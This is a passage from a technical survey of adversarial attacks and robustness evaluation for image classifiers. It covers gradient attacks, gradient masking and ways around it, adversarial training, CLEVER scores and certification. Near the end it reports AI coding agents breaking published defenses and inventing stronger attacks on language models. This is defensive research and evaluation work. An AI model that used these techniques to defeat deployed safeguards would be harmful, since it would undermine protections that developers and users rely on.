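Solving the minimization exactly gives the minimum adversarial distortion r*. Solving the maximization exactly shows whether r* exceeds ε, provided that a high enough loss always means a wrong answer. For the example network at the origin, r* is 0.5 in ℓ∞. If the loss is −m, the negative of the margin, then the largest loss within ε = 0.6 is 0.2, because the margin can fall to −0.2.

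Nobody can solve either problem exactly for a large network, so most attacks follow the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input value changes. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, but an attack tailored to a particular defense may need a different one. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice of loss the key component of such an attack.

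### One gradient step, or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which appeared in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in 2014, takes a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

The sign keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, so every input value moves by the full ε, up or down. For a linear classifier this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack. In a deep network the gradient describes the network's behavior only near x, and a large step can go past adversarial examples. Suppose a network has one input and the margin 0.5 − x + 3·ReLU(x − 0.6). From x = 0, a step of 1 lands at x = 1, where the margin is 0.7 and the prediction is unchanged. Three steps of 0.2 reach x = 0.6, where the margin is −0.1 and the prediction changes.

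Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. It starts at a random point in the ball and repeats

x(i+1) = Proj(x(i) + α · sign(∇L(x(i), y))),

where α is the step size and Proj moves any point that has left the ball back into it. For an ℓ∞ ball, Proj resets each value that went too far to the nearest permitted one.

On the example network with ε = 0.6, the outcome depends on the starting point.

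| Start | m at the start | Gradient of m | End of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | does not move |
| (0.1, 0.05) | 0.8 | (−2, 0) | (0.6, 0.05), m = −0.2 |
| (−0.1, 0.02) | 1 | (0, 0) | does not move |

At the origin, both ReLU units receive 0, where their output has a kink. Software usually sets the slope there to 0, so the gradient is zero and an attack that starts there doesn't move. At (0.1, 0.05), both units are on. Raising x1 lowers the margin, and x2 has no effect. With a step size of 0.2, an attack from this point moves to (0.3, 0.05) and then (0.5, 0.05). The next step leads to (0.7, 0.05), which the projection changes to (0.6, 0.05). The margin there is −0.2, the lowest in the ball. At (−0.1, 0.02), both units are off and the margin is flat, so an attack that starts there doesn't move either.

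Both units are off wherever x1 is below −|x2|, a quarter of the square. PGD succeeds from almost every other starting point, so a single random start fails about one time in four. Researchers therefore run the attack from several random points. Five independent starts all fail about once in a thousand tries.

We know these odds only because the example network is small enough to analyze completely. At ε = 0.4 the ball contains no adversarial example, so every run fails. At ε = 0.6 it contains many, but a run from (−0.1, 0.02) still fails. A failed run doesn't show whether the input is robust or the starting point was unlucky, so it gives no lower bound on r*.

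### Searching for the smallest change

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty in place of the strict requirement that the network give a wrong answer. Their attack minimizes c·‖x − x'‖ plus the loss for a chosen wrong class, in the notation of *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022). Minimizing this sum does not guarantee a misclassification, so the attacker has to try several values of c.

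Carlini and Wagner refined this approach in 2017. The version of their attack in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) minimizes

‖x' − x‖² + c · max(m(x'), 0),

where the distance is ℓ2 and m is the margin of the correct class. While the prediction is still correct, the second term pushes the margin down. Once the prediction is wrong that term is zero, and the optimizer only shortens the perturbation. A binary search finds a suitable c.

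For the example network at the origin, the minimum is at (c, 0) if c is below 0.5, and the margin there is 1 − 2c. With c = 0.2, for example, the margin is 0.6, so the attack fails. Once c reaches 0.5, the minimum is at (0.5, 0), the closest point on the decision boundary. However, an optimizer may not find the minimum. Plain gradient descent from (−0.1, 0.02) returns to the origin and stops, because only the distance term has a slope in that region.

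Using the margin instead of cross-entropy also avoids a numerical problem. If the correct class's logit leads by 120, the other classes have probabilities of about 10^−52, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy then becomes zero, so PGD stalls on a network that may be easy to fool. The gradient of the margin does not shrink as the network becomes more confident.

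### AutoAttack

PGD can also fail because of a poor step size or too few steps. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the loss. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradient.

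An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images. If two attacks each fool a network on 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same for both, together they fool it on 50. Robust accuracy is then 50 percent, while either attack alone would give 60 percent.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients if adversarial examples exist but the gradients are useless for finding them. The example network does this by accident in a quarter of the square. A defense can do it everywhere, for example by first rounding each input to two decimal places. The output then changes only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never leaves its starting point. Yet the ℓ∞ distance from the origin to class B grows only from 0.5 to about 0.505.

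*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) identified three ways defenses produce this effect and showed how to overcome each.

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because of a step like rounding. The remedy, called BPDA, runs the real defense forward but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Since rounding barely changes the input, the approximation can simply leave the input alone. From (0.1, 0.05) the gradient of the margin is again (−2, 0), and the attack reaches (0.6, 0.05) as before.
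- Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random changes, such as resizing the image differently each time. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages over many draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop before classifying the input. The attacker can rewrite the input as a function of another variable, chosen so that the loop leaves the input unchanged, and search over that variable instead.

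Athalye and colleagues also list checks whose failure should make an evaluator suspicious. One-step attacks should not beat attacks with many steps, and black-box attacks, which use only the network's outputs, should not beat those that use its gradients. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. An attack's success rate should rise with the budget and reach 100 percent when the budget is unlimited. The run from (−0.1, 0.02) fails several of these checks. It finds no adversarial examples at any ε, however large, even though about 9 percent of randomly chosen points in the ball of radius 0.6 are adversarial. The testing tool in *Auto-ART* (2026) automatically runs some of these checks before the main attacks.

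Passing the checks doesn't establish that a network is robust. Athalye and colleagues warn that the symptoms may not cover every case.

### Adversarial training

Since attacks find inputs on which a network fails, an obvious defense is to train on those inputs. Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form in a paper published in 2018. It chooses the network's weights θ to solve

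min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximization is the attack problem with a fixed radius, and PGD solves it approximately. For each batch of images, training runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. The attack must be rerun for every batch because the network keeps changing. With ten PGD steps, each update requires about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

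The loss that PGD finds is at most the true worst-case loss, so adversarial training minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. If PGD starts at (−0.1, 0.02) in the example network, it finds a margin of 1 when the worst case is −0.2, and training has no error to correct. The training loss may fall because the network has become more robust, or only because the attack has become worse at finding the network's mistakes. Training for certification avoids this ambiguity by minimizing an upper bound on the worst-case loss, according to Silva and Najafirad.

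The second possibility is a familiar problem in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step attacks. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, the network comes to resist the one-step attack, but PGD fools it almost every time. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45 percent. The only method that did better in that comparison used multi-step attacks and needed several times as much computation.

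*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary ones to estimate how much adversarial training reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Where the ordinary accuracy of exactly the same architecture was available, the average drop was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, at half the ℓ∞ budget. The CIFAR-100 average is based on only ten networks. The averages do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because they include early work and because some of the robust networks trained on extra images that their ordinary counterparts did not have.

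### Defenses that adapted attacks broke

Most other empirical defenses have done worse. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses presented at ICLR 2018 as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely, cutting accuracy to 9 percent or less, and one partially, leaving 55 percent accuracy on MNIST.

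The two defenses without masked gradients both used adversarial training. Madry and colleagues' defense kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or just under 8/255. Its accuracy under today's attacks is 44 percent, so the original estimate was close.

Researchers responded by testing defenses more carefully. The share of defense papers that included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the specific defense, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then studied thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and circumvented every one using existing techniques. In most cases, accuracy fell to that of an undefended or baseline network. The original evaluations had often reused, unchanged, an attack that had broken an earlier defense.

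The causes overlap, and most of the thirteen defenses had more than one.

| What the successful evaluation did | Defenses |
|---|---|
| Attacked the whole defense, including any preprocessing | 7 |
| Concentrated on the few components that mattered | 6 |
| Changed the goal, for example by aiming for a particular wrong class | 6 |
| Replaced a loss that could be high without a misclassification | 5 |
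| Used a different search method or better settings | 5 |
| Exposed adversarial training that had used a weak attack | 3 |

A badly chosen loss is a deeper problem than a masked gradient, because even a perfect optimizer would then fail to find adversarial examples. Many defenses that combined a new component with adversarial training turned out to be less robust than adversarial training alone, although several papers had claimed that such combinations were stronger than either part. The new component had weakened the attack that generated the training examples, so the network was never trained on the hard ones.

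Tramèr and colleagues note that the ideas behind these defenses may still have merit, but the evidence that the defenses worked did not hold up. By 2025, researchers had shown more than thirty published defenses to be ineffective. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) extended the pattern to language models, reporting that adaptive attacks fully or substantially broke twelve well-known defenses.

### Current robust accuracy

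RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended networks with AutoAttack and records the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The leader on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still the large network by Bartoldson and colleagues. Its accuracy under attack is almost 30 points higher than that of the 2018 network by Madry and colleagues, which has 87.14 percent accuracy on unaltered images and 44.04 percent under attack. Much of the progress came from larger networks and more data. The leader was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, and the next best networks of independent design used 50 million. On CIFAR-100, the leader has 75.22 percent accuracy on unaltered images and only 42.66 percent under attack.

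For 93 of the 98 defended networks on the CIFAR-10 list, the AutoAttack result and the best known result differ by less than 0.2 points. This small difference is reassuring only for networks on which someone has tried a better attack. A better attack can change the result, as it did for MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an adversarially trained network. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse had looked like an improvement in all three cases on the two lists.

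| Network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The adapted attack used BPDA, and the improvement disappeared each time. Bunzel still ranked the first of these networks as the most robust on CIFAR-10 in a 2026 comparison, at 75.28 percent.

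Some corrections have been larger. The robust accuracy of a network based on differential equations fell from 71.28 to 64.20 percent when attackers reused adversarial examples computed for the network it was built on. Another defense, k-winners-take-all, sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, which makes the scores jump erratically. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy to 18.50 percent, and thirty restarts of Square Attack, together with one of the PGD variants, reduced it to 7.40 percent. RobustBench therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

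One network near the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list was trained for certification, so its robust accuracy has a proven lower bound of 32.24 percent as well as the upper bound of 32.64 percent from AutoAttack. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.4 points, which no attack could establish alone. However, this training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, and the network classifies only 44.73 percent of them correctly.

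Adversarial training has held up best against adaptive attacks of any empirical defense, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that it scales poorly to larger models. Even the leading network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 20 points under attack.

### Automating the attacker

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" because each defense needs its own adjustments. AI agents, language models that can write and run code, now make some of those adjustments. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of 75 defenses and asked them to produce adversarial images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. Of these, 51 came from research code and 24 from a course, where they had been rewritten to be easy to analyze. An attack succeeded if it cut a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered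 images.

| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In an earlier version of the study, agents had to run each defense, obtain a gradient, carry out FGSM and finally carry out PGD. Agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 research defenses, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. Much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in it. Masked gradients also caused failures, and the agents never correctly repaired them at the PGD stage. Carlini and colleagues caution that a success in this test is not a definitive break of the published method, since they may have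 run some defenses in simplified form or with poor settings.

These results date from 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so they would probably succeed more often now. Agents can also invent attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), they started from more than 30 existing attacks on language models, repeatedly modified and tested them, and found new attacks that outperformed all the originals. This work is easy to automate because a program can check whether each attack succeeded by running the defended network on the perturbed input.

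## Estimating robustness without a guarantee

Attacks cannot give a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion r*, and in 2018 exact methods were too slow for networks of practical size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that verifying a single input could take a few hours even for a network of a few hundred units. Lower bounds took less computation, but Hein and Andriushchenko's formula covered only networks with one hidden layer, and multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers often gave a very loose bound. Researchers therefore wanted a number that did not depend on a particular attack and that they could compute for large image classifiers. Some estimated the lower bound instead of proving it. Others studied a different question, how often random noise causes an error.

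### The CLEVER score

Weng and colleagues introduced the best-known estimate, CLEVER, in 2018. It starts from a valid lower bound. Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class, and let L be the largest gradient norm of g within distance R of x:

L = max over ‖x' − x‖p ≤ R of ‖∇g(x')‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

A change δ inside this ball can lower g by at most L times its length, so

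g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖p.

The right-hand side stays positive while ‖δ‖p is below g(x)/L, so no change shorter than the smaller of g(x)/L and R can make the rival class win. The cap R is necessary because L bounds the gradients only inside the ball. With several rival classes, the lower bound on r* is the smallest of these radii. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and g(x)/L is the exact distance to the boundary. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient does not exist, but a straight line crosses only finitely many of them, so the argument works on each piece of the line.

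L is hard to find. An ImageNet picture in these experiments has 150,528 input values, far too many for an exhaustive search of the ball. Random sampling is possible, but the largest gradient norm in a sample cannot exceed L and is usually smaller. Dividing the margin by this underestimate gives a radius that is too large and may not be a valid lower bound.

CLEVER tries to correct for this with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the maximum of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The gradient norm cannot exceed L, so Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family, which has a finite upper end a:

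G(y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here G(y) is the probability that a maximum is at most y, b sets the spread of the distribution, and c sets its shape. The computation has four steps.

1. Draw 1,024 random points from the ball and compute the gradient norm at each.
2. Keep only the largest norm, and repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and take its upper end a as the estimate of L.
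4. Divide the margin by a, and report R instead if the result is larger than R.

In every setting, a goodness-of-fit test rejected the reverse Weibull distribution for at most 7 percent of the images, and usually for almost none. But the test only checks the fit to the sampled maxima, while the estimate of L depends on how the distribution continues beyond them.

The ℓ∞ score for the example network uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The margin at the origin is 1. The gradient is (−2, 0), (−1, −1) or (−1, 1) wherever at least one unit is on, so its norm there is 2. These regions fill three quarters of any square around the origin, and a sample with even one point from them gives a score of 1/2 = 0.5, which is exactly r*. In the remaining quarter, both units are off and the gradient is zero. If every sampled point came from that quarter, the estimate would be unbounded and CLEVER would report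 its cap, which was 5 in the experiments. This practically never happens with 1,024 points per batch.

The ℓ2 score is slightly harder to get right. The gradient norm is 2 only in the quarter of the ball where both units are on, and √2 in the half where one is on. If no sampled point lands in the steepest quarter, the score is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, although the true distance is 0.5. In a network with thousands of inputs, the steepest region may be such a small part of the ball that half a million sampled points all miss it.

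### The 2018 experiments

Weng and colleagues tested eight small networks, four each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and three large ImageNet classifiers. They compared the scores with the distances at which Carlini and Wagner's attack found adversarial examples. The table gives the ℓ2 results for 100 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen wrong class as the target. The times are calculated from the reported time per batch on one graphics card.

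| Network | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Images with a score above the attack distance | Time for 500 batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% | 24 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% | 42 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% | 74 minutes |

Using 50 or 100 batches usually gave similar scores and cut the time to between 2 and 15 minutes, an advance for networks that no verifier could handle.

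A score above the attack distance cannot be a valid lower bound, because the attack has already found an adversarial example at a smaller distance than the score. This happened for almost a quarter of the pictures with Inception-v3, though Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. The differences were larger on some small networks. For a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and the easiest wrong class as the target, the average score was 0.599 and the average attack distance was 0.262.

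The ℓ∞ scores on ImageNet never exceeded the attack distances but were about five times smaller, at 0.002 against 0.010 to 0.012. Weng and colleagues suggest that a wide gap may mean there is a stronger, undiscovered attack. The gap may equally come from the bound itself, which is calculated as if the steepest slope anywhere in the ball continued all the way to the boundary.

The scores were better at ranking networks. Defensive distillation, a defense that retrains a network on its own output probabilities, raised the average ℓ2 score of a CIFAR-10 network from 0.146 to 0.307 and the attack distance from 0.372 to 0.624. Another defense, which caps the output of each ReLU unit, lowered both numbers on CIFAR-10.

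### Goodfellow's objection and the reply

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues that CLEVER has the same weakness as the attacks it was meant to replace. If a network first rounds each input value up to the next multiple of 1/255, its output changes in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, as with the rounding defense in the previous section. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant.

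Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp to address the possible objection that the theory requires a Lipschitz function, which a function with jumps is not. The resulting function is Lipschitz, with a very large L because the ramps are steep, but a random point rarely lands on a ramp if the ramps are narrow enough.

If the ramps take up one billionth of each step in the example network, a random point has about a 2 in a billion chance of landing on a ramp in at least one of its two coordinates. A full CLEVER run of 512,000 points then has about a one in a thousand chance of sampling any nonzero gradient. Otherwise it returns 5, while the true ℓ∞ distance is still within 0.004 of 0.5.

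Goodfellow also pointed out that because computers round every number, ordinary networks can lose their gradients by accident, for example when a unit with an S-shaped response saturates. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens. Goodfellow added that an estimate of a bound, which is what CLEVER provides, is not itself a bound.

Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a tool for network designers, who know what their network does to its input. A designer can apply BPDA, the technique from the previous section that ignores the rounding step when computing gradients. They added that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and that its random points are likely to fall outside small areas of masked gradients.

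"On Extensions of CLEVER" tested CLEVER with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) on 100 images and DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier. It used two preprocessing steps that mask gradients: reducing each color value from 8 bits to 3, and JPEG compression. With random target classes, the average ℓ2 CLEVER score was 0.356 without preprocessing, 0.262 with fewer bits and 0.278 with JPEG. Gradient masking therefore did not inflate the scores when BPDA was used.

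Goodfellow's ramps satisfy every assumption of the theory and still make the estimate wrong, so no CLEVER score is a guarantee. The reply shows that designers can correct for masking they know about, but it does not solve silent failures. The claim by Weng and colleagues that their results "remedy the concerns" therefore goes too far. The errors on the 2018 networks also show that the score can be too high even when nobody deliberately masked the gradients.

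The same paper proposed a second score that takes curvature into account. If b is the gradient norm at x and a is now the largest curvature in the ball, a change of length r leaves a margin of at least g(x) − b·r − a·r²/2. On a CIFAR-10 network with smooth units and random targets, this score averaged 0.036 and the original score 0.049, while the attack distance was 0.264. The curvature score also relies on sampling to estimate the largest curvature, so it is not a guarantee either.

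### How often random noise causes an error

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the perturbation δ is drawn at random from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise in an ℓp ball, rather than chosen by an attacker. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) describes it as the proportion of harmless perturbations in the ball. The failure probability is one minus this probability.

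For the example network and uniform noise in the ℓ∞ ball, the failure probability is zero at ε = 0.5, about 0.1 percent at ε = 0.501, 1 percent at ε = 0.51 and 9 percent at ε = 0.6. Unlike r*, the failure probability measures how common errors are once they become possible.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed how to bound this probability with a proof. Existing verifiers can find a linear function A·x + d that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the ball. Let μ be its value at the original input. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower it by at most ε‖A‖1. Independent random changes partly cancel, and Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sums of independent random terms) gives

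failure probability ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖2²)),

provided that the noise in each input value is symmetric around zero and at most ε.

The linear classifier from the first section, with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and a score of 3, shows how far the two measures can diverge. Its exact ℓ∞ distance is about 0.038, so at ε = 0.04 FGSM changes the prediction in one step. For random noise of the same size, μ = 3 and ‖A‖2² = 784 × 0.01 = 7.84, so the failure probability is at most

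exp(−9 / (2 × 0.0016 × 7.84)) ≈ exp(−359), or less than 10^−155.

Adding random noise would practically never reveal this error, because almost all of the random changes would have to push in the same direction. An attacker who knows the weights can choose changes that do this and produce the error at once.

If a user accepts a failure probability of 0.01 percent, the formula gives ε ≈ 0.25 for this classifier, more than six times the worst-case radius. PROVEN's gains on real networks were smaller, averaged over ten images with independent noise in each pixel.

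| Network | Worst-case radius | Radius at 0.01% failure probability | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0275 | 0.0491 | 79% |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0316 | 0.0556 | 76% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0096 | 0.0129 | 34% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 0.0023 | 0.0026 | 16% |

The linear bound is probably the reason, because it has to hold over the whole ball and gets looser as the ball grows, whether or not random noise ever reaches the extreme points. For the second network in the table, accepting a failure probability of up to 95 percent raises the radius only from 0.0556 to 0.0582. At that radius, the bound is almost zero even at the unaltered image.

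The description of these simulations oddly limits the noise to the worst-case radius, where the existing certificate already excludes every error. If the calculations also used this limit, the larger radii are not evidence about larger noise. The theorem does not have this problem, and applying it takes very little computation beyond the worst-case certificate.

### Measuring rare failures by simulation

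*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the failure probability without any linear bound. Plain sampling is impractical for rare errors. If noise causes an error 3 times in 10 million, finding the first error takes more than 3 million draws on average. The paper instead uses adaptive multi-level splitting, which moves samples toward the errors in stages.

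1. Draw 10,000 randomly perturbed inputs and keep the tenth with the lowest margins. The highest margin among those becomes the threshold.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy by many small random steps that may not take its margin above the threshold.
3. Repeat both steps until the threshold reaches zero, where errors begin.

Each full stage multiplies the estimate by 0.1, and the last factor is the share of the final set that the network misclassifies. Six full stages and a final share of 0.3 give 0.1^6 × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million. If no errors existed, the process would never end, so the program stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

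Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already settled 500 statements about the network, of which 172 had counterexamples. Splitting found a counterexample for all 172 and none for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws missed 8 of the 172 and took about 3 minutes per statement, while splitting took about 3 seconds. On a CIFAR-100 network with about 2 million parameters, each splitting estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

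Any counterexample the method finds proves that errors exist, but a result of zero is only statistical evidence. The program returns zero when the estimated failure probability falls below a set minimum, which was e^−250 (about 10^−109) in one experiment. The linear classifier above has a failure probability below 10^−155 at ε = 0.04, so the program would return zero even though FGSM finds a counterexample in one step. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, with an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

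### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Real networks show the same divergence. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks. The table shows some of its results for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image stays so under uniform noise.

| Training | No noise | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | AutoAttack |
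|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial, aimed at noise (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

The ordinary network withstands almost all small random noise but fails on every image under attack. Training with random noise helps against noise but not against attacks, while adversarial training helps against both. AT-PR trains on adversarial examples from the widest region of errors it can find rather than those with the highest loss. It takes about five times as long as PGD training.

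Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and tentatively suggest that separate methods may be unnecessary. However, the noise columns make adversarial training look better than it is, because they leave out the images that each network already gets wrong without noise. Multiplying each figure by the network's accuracy without noise gives a fairer comparison. At a noise level of 0.03, the ordinary network is right on about 93 percent of all images and the PGD-trained one on about 84 percent. The PGD-trained network does better only with stronger noise. At 0.12, it is right on about 80 percent of images, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary network. For a camera with faint sensor noise and no attacker, ordinary training would be the better choice.

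Training for noise can also reduce robustness to attacks. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives extreme adversarial examples less weight during training. Compared with PGD training, this raised the probabilistic robustness of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 77.0 to 80.6 percent at the largest noise level tested, but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8 to 32.5 percent. The training framework in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this trade-off explicit by requiring robustness to most perturbations instead of all. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a simple measure for networks that predict numbers. It uses only the network's outputs and suggests, with high probability, an upper bound on the mean squared error under noise of a given size.

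### Which number suits which purpose

Zhao links worst-case robustness to security and probabilistic robustness to safety and reliability. Which measure to use depends on whether someone chooses the perturbation or it arises by chance.

| Number | What it establishes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Distance found by an attack | An adversarial example exists at that distance | Showing that a network is fragile |
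| CLEVER score | Nothing with certainty | Comparing similar networks; looking for weak attacks |
| Failure probability from simulation | How often the assumed noise causes an error, within sampling error | Reliability when nobody chooses the noise |
| PROVEN bound | A proven limit on that frequency | The same, where the linear bounds are tight enough |
| Certified radius | No change within the radius alters the prediction | Security under the stated threat model |

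A method that uses sampling does not necessarily belong in the third row, because methods such as randomized smoothing use random noise to certify a worst-case radius.

A failure probability is useful because engineers can compare it with an acceptable error rate. If a camera delivers 30 pictures per second and independent noise causes an error in one picture per million, an error occurs about every nine hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on the rest of the system, such as a second sensor or a rule that ignores single-frame errors. Zhao notes that nobody has yet established a rigorous method for extending such estimates from the network to the whole system.

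The estimate also depends on the noise model. At the 0.12 level in PRBench, the ordinary ResNet-18 keeps 47 percent of its correct predictions under uniform noise, but only about 30 percent under Gaussian or Laplace noise, which occasionally produce much larger changes. An engineer therefore has to measure the noise in the real sensor before relying on the probability.

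## Why a guarantee must also be cheap to compute

A weak guarantee is easy to obtain, since a radius of 0 is always valid. Checking every pattern of on and off ReLU units gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, as it did for the four patterns of the example network, but larger networks can have too many patterns to check. A unit is unstable if its input can be positive or negative within the permitted changes, and a network with 60 unstable units has up to 2^60 patterns, or about 10^18. At a million patterns per second, checking them all would take more than 36,000 years. Attacks and CLEVER scores can be computed even for large networks, but neither rules out a closer adversarial example.

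A certified radius can also be valid and fast to compute but too small to be useful. In *Towards Fast Computation*, Weng and colleagues tested an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00007, about 2,000 times smaller than the distance at which an attack succeeded. Their method, Fast-Lin, replaces each unstable ReLU with linear bounds. It certified a radius of 0.022, within a factor of seven of the attack distance, in about one second per image.

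Boopathy and colleagues compared the methods available in 2018 on these points. Part of their comparison looks like this:

| Method | Bound well above zero | Several hidden layers | Fast on larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex and Planet, two exact verifiers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Product of the layers' Lipschitz constants | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hein and Andriushchenko's formula | Yes | No | Yes |
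| Fast-Lin | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is somewhat optimistic. On a CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units, Fast-Lin took 26 seconds per image and certified a radius of 0.0017, about a fourteenth of the distance at which the attack succeeded.

### Who asks for guarantees

Laws and standards require less than provable guarantees, but Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call such guarantees essential for critical decisions a system makes on its own, where a failure could cause harm or high costs. They also warn that certification takes a lot of computation and recommend it only where safety or security is critical.

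Aircraft manufacturers need approval from a certification authority before an aircraft can carry a new system. The verification competition described by Ladner and colleagues included networks from Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, that predict when a component will wear out. The company says that approval of safety-critical functions requires "high-assurance design and verification methods", and that checking robustness is a crucial step. These methods could include formal proofs, but the company does not single them out. In 2023 Collins and EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published a technical report on using formal methods for machine learning, but it does not set rules.

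Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers must guard against where appropriate, and it accepts backup systems as one way to achieve robustness. It does not set a radius or a minimum certified accuracy, and does not mention formal proof.

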